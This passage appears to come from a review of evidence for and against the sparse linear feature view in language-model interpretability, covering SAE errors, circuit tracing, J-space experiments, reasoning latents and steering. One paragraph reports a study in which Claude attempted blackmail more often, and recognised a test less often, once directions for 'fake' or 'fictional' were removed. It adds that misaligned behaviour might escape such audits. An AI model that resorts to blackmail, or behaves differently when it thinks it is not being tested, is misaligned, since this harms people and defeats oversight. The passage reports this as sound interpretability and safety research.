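Sun and colleagues raise the same concern. Sentence-tracking and paragraph-tracking latents were hard to tell apart, as one would expect if the SAE had learned mixtures of the two features.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication or rebuttal of their results in 2026, but a related finding fits this explanation. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Gerasimov et al., 2026) compared SAEs trained from different random starting points. Latents that rarely had a match in another run were concentrated in a few subspaces that did recur. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs learn the same subspace but different axes within it. The finding isn't specifically about dense latents, so it supports the explanation only indirectly. Delisle and Tan's finding that SAEs became more reproducible once the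 dominant direction was handled separately also fits the explanation.

### Correlated features and SAEs that are too small

An SAE can also mix features because it has too few latents. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this with a single latent and two perpendicular features of length 1. Suppose the first feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with the second on another 10%. A latent that points exactly along the first feature misses the second on 10% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting the latent so that it contains 0.96 of the first direction and 0.29 of the second lowers the reconstruction error to 0.07, even though the tilted latent describes the features less accurately.

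In feature hedging, the SAE latent for one feature picks up part of another feature correlated with it. If the two features tend to exclude each other, the latent picks up a negative amount of the other. Correlation between the features is enough to cause this. Unlike absorption, which comes from the sparsity penalty, hedging comes from the reconstruction error, and it gets worse as the SAE gets smaller.

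Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and checking whether the existing latents moved along the new directions. The existing latents did move at every SAE size tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, but much less in the larger SAEs.

The constant term that the SAE adds to every reconstruction is also affected. In a toy example with two independent features and one latent, the latent learned the first feature correctly. The constant term learned the second at 0.2 of its strength, because that feature was active on 20% of inputs. An always-on direction in a dictionary may therefore be the average of features that have no latent.

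### Choosing the wrong number of active latents

The number of active latents per token, L0, causes similar problems. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features that are really active per token. Developers usually treat it as a free choice that trades sparsity against accuracy.

In one of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy datasets, 50 perpendicular features lay in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. An SAE with L0 = 11 recovered all of them. With L0 = 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for the most frequent features were particularly bad. Training led to this mixing because it reduced the error. With only five active latents allowed, a dictionary with exactly the right directions had an average squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the mixed dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that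 when L0 is too low, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

Setting L0 too high also produced latents that mixed features, but many latents were still correct, and lowering L0 to the correct value during training corrected the rest. Starting with L0 too low and then raising it did not fully correct the latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the correct L0 for a language model by measuring the average overlap between the latents' decoder directions. This overlap should be higher when latents mix in pieces of the same features, and in the toy data it was lowest at the correct L0. In one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The latents were also best at detecting known concepts near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

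The 200 is only a rough estimate of k, the number of active features. For Gemma, overlap stayed low over a wide range of L0, so the method is better at ruling out values that are too small than at picking the right one. The theory also assumes one-dimensional features, and a curved feature that takes several latents to approximate would raise the estimate. At L0 = 750, some latents in Gemma seemed to be active too often and others too rarely, so there may be no single L0 that suits them all.

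Dense features take up a larger share of an SAE's active latents when L0 is small. A hundred latents that are each active on at least 10% of tokens account for at least ten of the active latents on an average token, which is a fifth of the total if L0 is 50. Penalising dense latents leaves room for others, but the SAE then has to reconstruct the same signal from other latents or leave it in the reconstruction error.

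### What dictionaries leave out

Dense signals could also be hiding in the SAE residual. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, divide it into three parts:

- features that the SAE has not learned, usually because they are rare
- a dense part, which does not fit into any small linear subspace and which no sparse dictionary can capture
- errors that the SAE adds itself, for example by giving a learned feature the wrong value

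Sun and colleagues use "dense" in a different sense. Their dense latents lie in a small subspace that the SAE captures, whereas the dense part of the residual is whatever the SAE can't capture, which could include noise or nonlinear features.

A simple case in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) helps explain why an SAE might miss such a part. In it, an activation vector contains one steady direction and random variation spread evenly over many others. Suppose the steady direction always has the value 1, and the variation covers 100 directions with a typical value of 0.1 in each. The two parts then have the same average squared length. But if the SAE discards values smaller than 0.3, it keeps the steady direction and only about 3% of the variation, even if all its directions are correct.

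Engels and colleagues could not observe the three parts directly, so they measured how much of the residual a linear function of the original activation vector could predict. They used SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, fitting the linear functions on 150,000 tokens and testing them on another 97,000.

They first predicted the residual's squared length, and explained 70% to 95% of its variance. One would expect this if the residual consisted largely of ordinary sparse features. For example, suppose it contains two perpendicular features with directions w₁ and w₂ and strengths 2 and 3. A readout along 2w₁ + 3w₂ gives 4 when only the first is active, 9 when only the second is, and 13 when both are, which equals the squared length in each case.

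Predicting the whole residual vector was harder. A linear map explained between 15% and 72% of it, and less for larger SAEs. Engels and colleagues suggest that the part the map explained is mostly unlearned features and the dense part, while the rest is mostly errors the SAE adds. They reason that a linear map should have trouble predicting the errors an SAE adds, because an SAE is a nonlinear function of its input.

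Some further results support the division. A second SAE trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for one trained on the nonlinear part, and its latents were slightly easier to interpret. Choosing the active latents with a better procedure reduced the total error by a few percent but hardly changed the nonlinear part. This is a little surprising if the nonlinear part consists of the SAE's own errors, but the procedure still used the old dictionary, and wrong directions in it would cause errors however well the latents were chosen.

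Engels and colleagues also tested the method on artificial activations made from the latents of a real SAE. They added random noise to represent either the dense part or the SAE's errors, and the method's estimates had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts added. But when they built the activations from random directions, the method gave the wrong pattern even without noise. Its estimates therefore depend on real features being arranged much like SAE latents.

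### Does the error have a floor?

If the residual consisted only of unlearned features, it should keep shrinking as dictionaries grow. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant across the available sizes. Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve for the total share of variance left unexplained by an SAE with *n* latents as

0.186 + 2.708/*n*^0.317.

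| Number of latents | Unexplained variance according to the fit |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% |
| 131,072 | 25% |
| 1,048,576 | 22% |
| Unlimited | 18.6% |

On this curve, making the SAE 64 times larger reduces the unexplained share by less than a third, and no SAE of any size reduces it below 18.6%. Gao and colleagues also found that a curve with a constant term fitted their results much better than one without.

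But the error floor is an extrapolation, and a very slow decline can look like a constant. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on pure random noise, and the error fell in proportion to 1/*n*^0.04, where *n* is the number of latents. At that rate, 64 times as many latents remove only 15% of the error. For GPT-2's activations the exponent was about 0.26, so the same increase would remove 66%. The error on a mixture of the two would seem to level off within the range anyone has tested, although it would eventually shrink to zero. Curved features could have the same effect, since SAEs trained on hollow spheres improved almost as slowly as those trained on noise.

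The floor may also depend on L0. Engels and colleagues found a smaller nonlinear part in SAEs with more active latents, and an L0 of 60 is well below the roughly 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated for a smaller Gemma model. In some other layers, the nonlinear part also shrank a little as dictionaries grew. The fit therefore shows that adding latents to this kind of SAE has diminishing returns. It doesn't prove that 18.6% of the variance is dense, or that a different method couldn't capture it.

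The size of the residual is also a poor guide to how much it matters to the model's behaviour, which needs separate tests.

### Is there room for dense features?

Dense latents contradict the claim that every feature is sparse, but not superposition itself. The toy models predict that very frequent features get their own dimensions, which could account for dense latents if there are few enough for each to have its own dimension.

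Layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and the shares that Sun and colleagues report imply that its SAE has roughly 100 to 125 dense latents. These would take up about 5% of the space if each needed its own dimension, and less than 3% if nearly all of them form opposite pairs. Earlier layers probably need less, because the number of dense latents rises in the last two layers. There is therefore enough room for the dense directions that SAEs have found.

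Nobody seems to have tested directly whether the model reserves dimensions for dense features. One could measure what share of each sparse latent's squared length lies in the dense subspace. If that subspace had 55 dimensions, the share for a random direction would be about 2.4%. If the model reserves the subspace for dense features, the share for sparse latents should be close to zero. A higher share would be harder to interpret, because feature hedging can mix dense features into sparse latents even if the model keeps dense and sparse features apart. The entropy latents suggest some separation, since they lie largely in directions that the last step ignores.

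The dense part of the residual would be harder to reconcile with the toy models' prediction because, by definition, it does not fit into a small subspace. The model could not give it its own dimensions without leaving much less room for everything else, so sparse features would have to share their dimensions with a signal that is always present. If that signal is only noise, it limits how accurately the model can read the sparse features. But if the model uses information in the signal, a larger dictionary of the same kind would be the wrong way to look for that information.

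## Which behaviours sparse linear features leave unexplained

If none of the latents in a dictionary accounts for something a model does, the dictionary may have missed an ordinary feature, or the model may not store the information as a few active directions. Searching the latents can't distinguish these explanations, but fitting a readout directly to the activations sometimes can. Gemma's SAEs had gaps in their latents for first letters, yet a linear probe found the letters easily, so the dictionaries were at fault. In the smallest recurrent networks that repeated random tokens, linear probes also failed, but a readout that removed one token at a time succeeded. This result is much better evidence about the representation itself than gaps in a dictionary are.

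Linear readouts also work on dense features and on circles, so they are less helpful for testing whether features are sparse or need only one dimension. That evidence has to come from interventions. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. Showing that the sparse view misses a behaviour requires evidence near the top of this scale, far above a failed search through a dictionary.

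The share of variance that a dictionary leaves unexplained doesn't show which behaviours it fails to explain. If a model's answer depends on a direction that carries 1% of the variance, an SAE that explains 95% of the variance may miss that direction completely.

### Influence that passes through errors

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) measures what sparse features miss by its influence on the model's output instead of by its share of the variance. The method replaces a model's MLP blocks, the groups of neurons that process each token between attention steps, with transcoders. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts a block's output from the block's input instead of rebuilding the same vector. For a given prompt, the method then produces a graph that connects the input tokens, the active latents and the possible next tokens. An error node supplies the difference wherever a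 transcoder's prediction is off.

The replacement score is the share of influence from input to output that travels only through latents, with each path weighted by its strength. If two paths carry 60% and 40% of the influence and the weaker one passes through an error node, the score is 0.6. In an 18-layer model, ordinary transcoders scored 0.37. Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer and can write to all later ones, scored 0.61, so 39% of the influence still passed through at least one error node.

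Most of this improvement seems to come from shorter paths. The average path had 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones. If every path had the average length, the share of influence that stays within latents at each step would rise only from about 76% to 81%, and shorter paths alone would have raised the score to about 0.54.

Cross-layer latents shorten the paths in a graph, which is an advantage if the model is only carrying information from layer to layer, since one latent can then replace several copies. But a cross-layer latent could also skip a real intermediate step. Skipping the step lowers the sparsity penalty because fewer latents are active, so a graph can match the model's output and still misdescribe how the model reached it. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given. For line-breaking in Claude, even a graph with a perfect score would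 omit the comparison between the character count and the line width, because that comparison determines where the boundary heads attend.

In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers judged that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because this figure is subjective and covers only prompts they selected, it doesn't measure how much of the model's computation the method explains. It does suggest that the method usually failed, even for people who knew it well.

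Errors matter in circuits built from SAEs too. Marks and colleagues, who traced how a small model makes verbs agree with their subjects, measured a circuit's faithfulness as

(circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated),

where the score is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb. If the full model scores 3, the ablated model 0 and the circuit 2.4, the faithfulness is 0.8. The severe disruption described earlier came from removing the SAE errors in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Removing them also limited how faithful a circuit could be, however many latents the circuit contained. Removing the errors from the outputs of attention and MLP blocks did less damage.

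This difference makes sense because information missing from the residual stream is unavailable to every later layer, whereas the model can compensate for a fault in a single block. Small losses can also add up. If each of 26 layers kept 95% of what the model needs and the losses compounded, only 26% would remain.

However, the ablation doesn't show whether the errors hold rare features, dense signals or the SAE's own mistakes. Removing them may also harm performance by giving later layers activations unlike any they normally receive. Replacing each error with one from an unrelated prompt would test this. If the model then worked normally, that would mean it needs errors of the usual size and shape but not the information in them.

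### A small component with large effects

The best recent evidence for the sparse view comes from another Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which mainly examined Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activation vector would affect the final layer at the same token and later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts and combined the average with the output head to get one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the activation vector along a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output that token now or later.

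They then approximated each activation vector by a sum of a few of these directions with positive weights, usually at most 25, and called the set of all such sums the J-space. The directions work like an SAE's dictionary, except that they come from their effect on the output instead of from reconstruction. In the middle layers, about 25 directions were typically active, and they never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would.

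Researchers asked a model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept's vector into a J-space part, which held a median of 6–7% of its variance, and a remainder. They then swapped one concept for another using either part, scaling both changes to the same size. Swapping the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's top five candidates for the next word in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

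This result is less surprising than the percentages suggest, because reaching the top five is easier than changing the answer and the researchers had chosen the directions for their effect on the model's output. A second experiment is more convincing because it concerns a concept that never appears in the output. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. Swapping the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6.

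For 90 prompts of this kind, the researchers compared average activations to find a direction for the unspoken concept without using the J-space, and again split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held about 10–15% of the variance. Swapping it produced the new concept's answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect seems to pass through the J-space in later layers.

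SAE training only weakly penalizes errors in such a component, since losing all of it would raise the reconstruction error by only a few percentage points. A useful next experiment would split an SAE's residual into a J-space part and a remainder, then test how much each affects multi-step answers. If the J-space part mattered more, the damage from removing SAE errors would come largely from sparse features the dictionary had missed. If the remainder mattered more, dense or nonlinear storage would become a more likely explanation.

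The J-space is also incomplete. It has directions only for concepts with a single-token name, and its readouts make little sense in the first third of the layers. The researchers also tested whether a single swap, such as exchanging France for China, changes the model's answers to many different questions, such as those about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength.

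Failures were concentrated where the original concept's direction was already weak, and number words did especially badly. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a form that doesn't align with the directions for number words. The circles Llama-3.1-8B uses for sums would fit the second explanation, but nobody has shown that this causes Claude's failures.

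The readout is also just a list, so it can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are present but not how they are related. The experiments therefore don't address how a model binds properties to objects.

### Tasks that bypass the J-space

The same study found tasks that hardly depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the question that followed. Claude then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text. The results were similar for eight passages.

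The separation is clearer in line-breaking, where the counting curve that controls the line breaks seems to work separately from the sparse directions Claude uses to report the count. When Claude only had to continue a text of fixed width, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and changing counts there from the forties to the sixties did not move the line break. When Claude was asked how many characters a line contained, the same change moved its answer from 46 to 65. An auditor who asked Claude about its character counts and checked the answers against the J-space would therefore learn little about how it breaks lines.

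A computation that bypasses the J-space may still use sparse linear features rather than dense or curved ones. The J-space covers only part of what a sparse dictionary could contain. Most SAE latents lie outside it, and many of those represent syntax and other routine details. An ordinary latent for Spanish text, for example, might well keep the continuation in Spanish. The evidence that line-breaking uses a curve comes from separate experiments that intervened on the curve itself.

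The part of a concept outside the J-space can still affect behaviour. *Pranav Viswanath's Shortform* describes an experiment that injected the J-space part and the remainder of concepts such as "secrecy" separately into a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model reported the J-space part but not the remainder. The remainder still influenced what the model wrote, and a separate tool that translates activations into text detected it. This brief forum report is much weaker evidence than Anthropic's experiments, but it is a reason not to treat the remainder as noise.

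Sparse directions evidently influence behaviour that auditors care about. In a test scenario that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity for blackmail, the researchers removed J-space directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 responses, and the share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%. Some of the effect may have come through the model's written reasoning, since removing a word's direction also makes the model less likely to write that word. The researchers caution that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space, as line-breaking does.

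### The search for reasoning latents

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and several groups have looked for latents that drive this process, usually by selecting those that are more active on written reasoning than on ordinary text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* argues that this method tends to find latents that respond to cue words such as "wait" instead.

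The argument is a theorem about the simple case described earlier, in which an activation vector contains one steady direction and random variation spread evenly over many others. Here the steady direction is a cue that accompanies all reasoning, and the variation is whatever differs between one piece of reasoning and another. Suppose the variation has an average squared length of b² and covers r directions, and an SAE with exactly the right directions pays a penalty of λ times the sum of its latents' values. The average squared length it recovers from the variation is then at most

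b²·√(2/π)·e^(−u²/2)/u, with u = λ√r/(2b).

With b = 1 and λ = 0.6, the penalty shrinks a cue of value 1 to 0.7. The SAE recovers at most 0.3% of the variation's squared length if r = 100, and about two billionths if r = 400. The fraction is smaller at r = 400 because each direction carries less of the same total.

The theorem describes what an SAE would miss if reasoning took the form of a random vector spread evenly over many directions, but it doesn't show that reasoning has that form. Such a vector isn't sparse in any coordinate system, so the theorem assumes dense activity. If each way of making an argument had its own direction instead, few would be active at once and a large enough dictionary could capture them. In the small transformers that tracked five hidden processes, all the beliefs were active on every token, but they took up only about ten dimensions.

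For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 latents that differed most between reasoning and ordinary text. For each latent, they inserted a few of its most strongly associated tokens into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became significantly more active, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations and using the most successful of several ways of inserting the tokens. In the 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% of the latents had effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

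The researchers looked more closely at 248 of the latents that passed this test. They had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each latent detects, then try to write non-reasoning text that activated it strongly and paraphrases of real reasoning that barely activated it. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each. None of the latents qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and the procedure classified 236 as something else with high confidence. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

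These results are good evidence that a latent's average activity is not enough to identify it as a reasoning feature, but weaker evidence that models lack such features. A determined search for counterexamples might turn up exceptions to the proposed meaning of almost any latent, so it would help to run the same procedure on latents with an accepted meaning, such as one for French text. The inputs were also only 64 tokens long, so a feature that tracks whether an argument has gone wrong over several paragraphs would have had little chance to appear. The study itself leaves open whether reasoning is spread over many latents or stored nonlinearly.

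A small steering test in the same study is harder to interpret. Steering Gemma 3 12B along the direction of each of three candidate latents, at twice the latent's maximum strength, never improved accuracy. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. These drops are larger than "minimal", the word used in the study's abstract, but steering this strongly might harm the model along almost any direction.

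In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) report latents that do seem to matter for reasoning. They trained an SAE on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and suppressed the three latents with the highest total activity while the model was thinking. This made the model's mathematical formatting worse. Suppressing one of the latents also made the output longer and more repetitive, with more phrases about the model's own thinking.

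This shows that the model depends on those directions, but perhaps not specifically for reasoning. Selecting latents for high total activity favours those that are active on most tokens, whatever they represent. The most active one peaked at 75.2 on easy problems, 72.8 on medium ones and 73.9 on hard ones, as one would expect from a general signal that is always present. Suppressing equally active latents in ordinary writing would show whether it causes similar damage there.

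A latent for reasoning in general may also be the wrong thing to look for. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, the J-space readouts showed 21, then 42, then 49 as the leading number in successive layers. In that case the reasoning consisted of particular intermediate results, each with its own direction. A long written argument also stores many of its intermediate results in the text, where the model can reread them, so no dictionary for a single activation vector would contain them all. Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each token harmed Claude's answers to school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

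### When adding a direction fails

Steering a model by adding a direction for a behaviour often works on average but has no effect, or the opposite effect, on many individual prompts. If the model stored the behaviour along that one direction, adding it should produce more of the behaviour on nearly every prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tests what distinguishes the behaviours that are easy to steer, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about the attitudes and personality of Llama 2-7B-Chat.

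For each question, Braun recorded the activations with the answer that matches the behaviour, a⁺, and with the one that doesn't, a⁻. The steering vector s is the average of a⁺ − a⁻ over 250 questions. Two measures predicted how well it would work on 500 other questions:

- directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between s and the individual differences a⁺ − a⁻
- separability, the distance between the average positive and negative activations along s, divided by their typical spread

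Behaviours that scored higher on either measure had larger steering effects and fewer prompts on which steering backfired. Both measures can be computed before any steering, so a low score can serve as a warning. Changing how the training prompts were written helped little. The seven versions produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well on average and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

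Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour, and suggests that the representation is often nonlinear. The first part follows fairly directly from the measurements, but the second is an inference. A behaviour such as "wants more power" might combine separate linear features for money, status and control over others. Suppose a behaviour involves r perpendicular features, all equally common, and each question changes one of them by the same amount. The cosine similarity between s and each difference is then 1/√r, which is 0.5 for four features, so agreement is low even though every feature is linear and sparse.

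Another of Braun's results gives little evidence for linear storage. For a behaviour that was hard to steer, the positive and negative activations overlapped along s, but linear classifiers separated them perfectly. The classifiers were tested on the same 1,000 activation vectors they had been fitted to, and each vector has 4,096 entries. With so many dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing the classifiers on new questions would be more informative.

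A third possibility is that a behaviour lies on a curve. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with a single SAE latent is often brittle because the latent covers only a short piece of a curve, so strengthening it pushes the activations off the curve. Grouping similar questions and fitting a separate vector to each group could distinguish these explanations. If a behaviour consists of several linear features, each vector should work on new questions of its own type. If it lies on a curve, the vectors should rotate gradually from one group to the next, as the probes for the mean of a list of numbers did in Llama.

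### Six behaviours and what would change the verdict

The table applies these distinctions to six behaviours for which part of the sparse linear view is in doubt. "Measured" means experiments on a trained language model directly support the entry. "Inferred" means the entry is extrapolated from results from toy models, other tasks or failed searches.

| Behaviour | Assumption that fails | Strength of the evidence | Measured or inferred | Observation that would overturn it |
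|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking position and length | Features are rarely active and need only one dimension | Strong: interventions on the counting curve changed where Claude broke lines | Measured for line-breaking | An edit that adds five characters to some counts fails on counts left out when fitting it |
| Regulating confidence | Features are rarely active | Moderate: removing one pair of latents in Gemma 2 2B lowered entropy, and did so much less with the proposed mechanism blocked | Measured for that pair, inferred for similar latents | Rarely active latents in a better dictionary reproduce the pair's whole effect |
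| Binding properties to entities | A list of active features, each with a fixed meaning, describes the input | Moderate that some models use arbitrary labels, weak on how often they do | Inferred | A sparse dictionary shows which object has which property in combinations absent from its training data |
| Using cyclic quantities | Each feature needs only one dimension | Strong that models read days and months from circles, weaker that they calculate with those circles | Measured for reading days and months, inferred for other cycles | Separate edits to each day's latent work as well as moving around the circle, including for positions between days |
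| Updating beliefs in context | A quantity keeps the same direction at all its values | Moderate: probe directions rotated in Llama-3.2-1B, and straight-line steering distorted its predictions | Measured for lists of numbers, inferred for ordinary text | A few fixed directions recover and control the mean and spread at values left out of the fit |
| Long reasoning | Possibly that only a few directions are active at once | Weak: candidate latents failed, but a poor dictionary could also explain this | Inferred | A latent withstands paraphrases and inserted cue words, and removing it harms reasoning much more than fluency |
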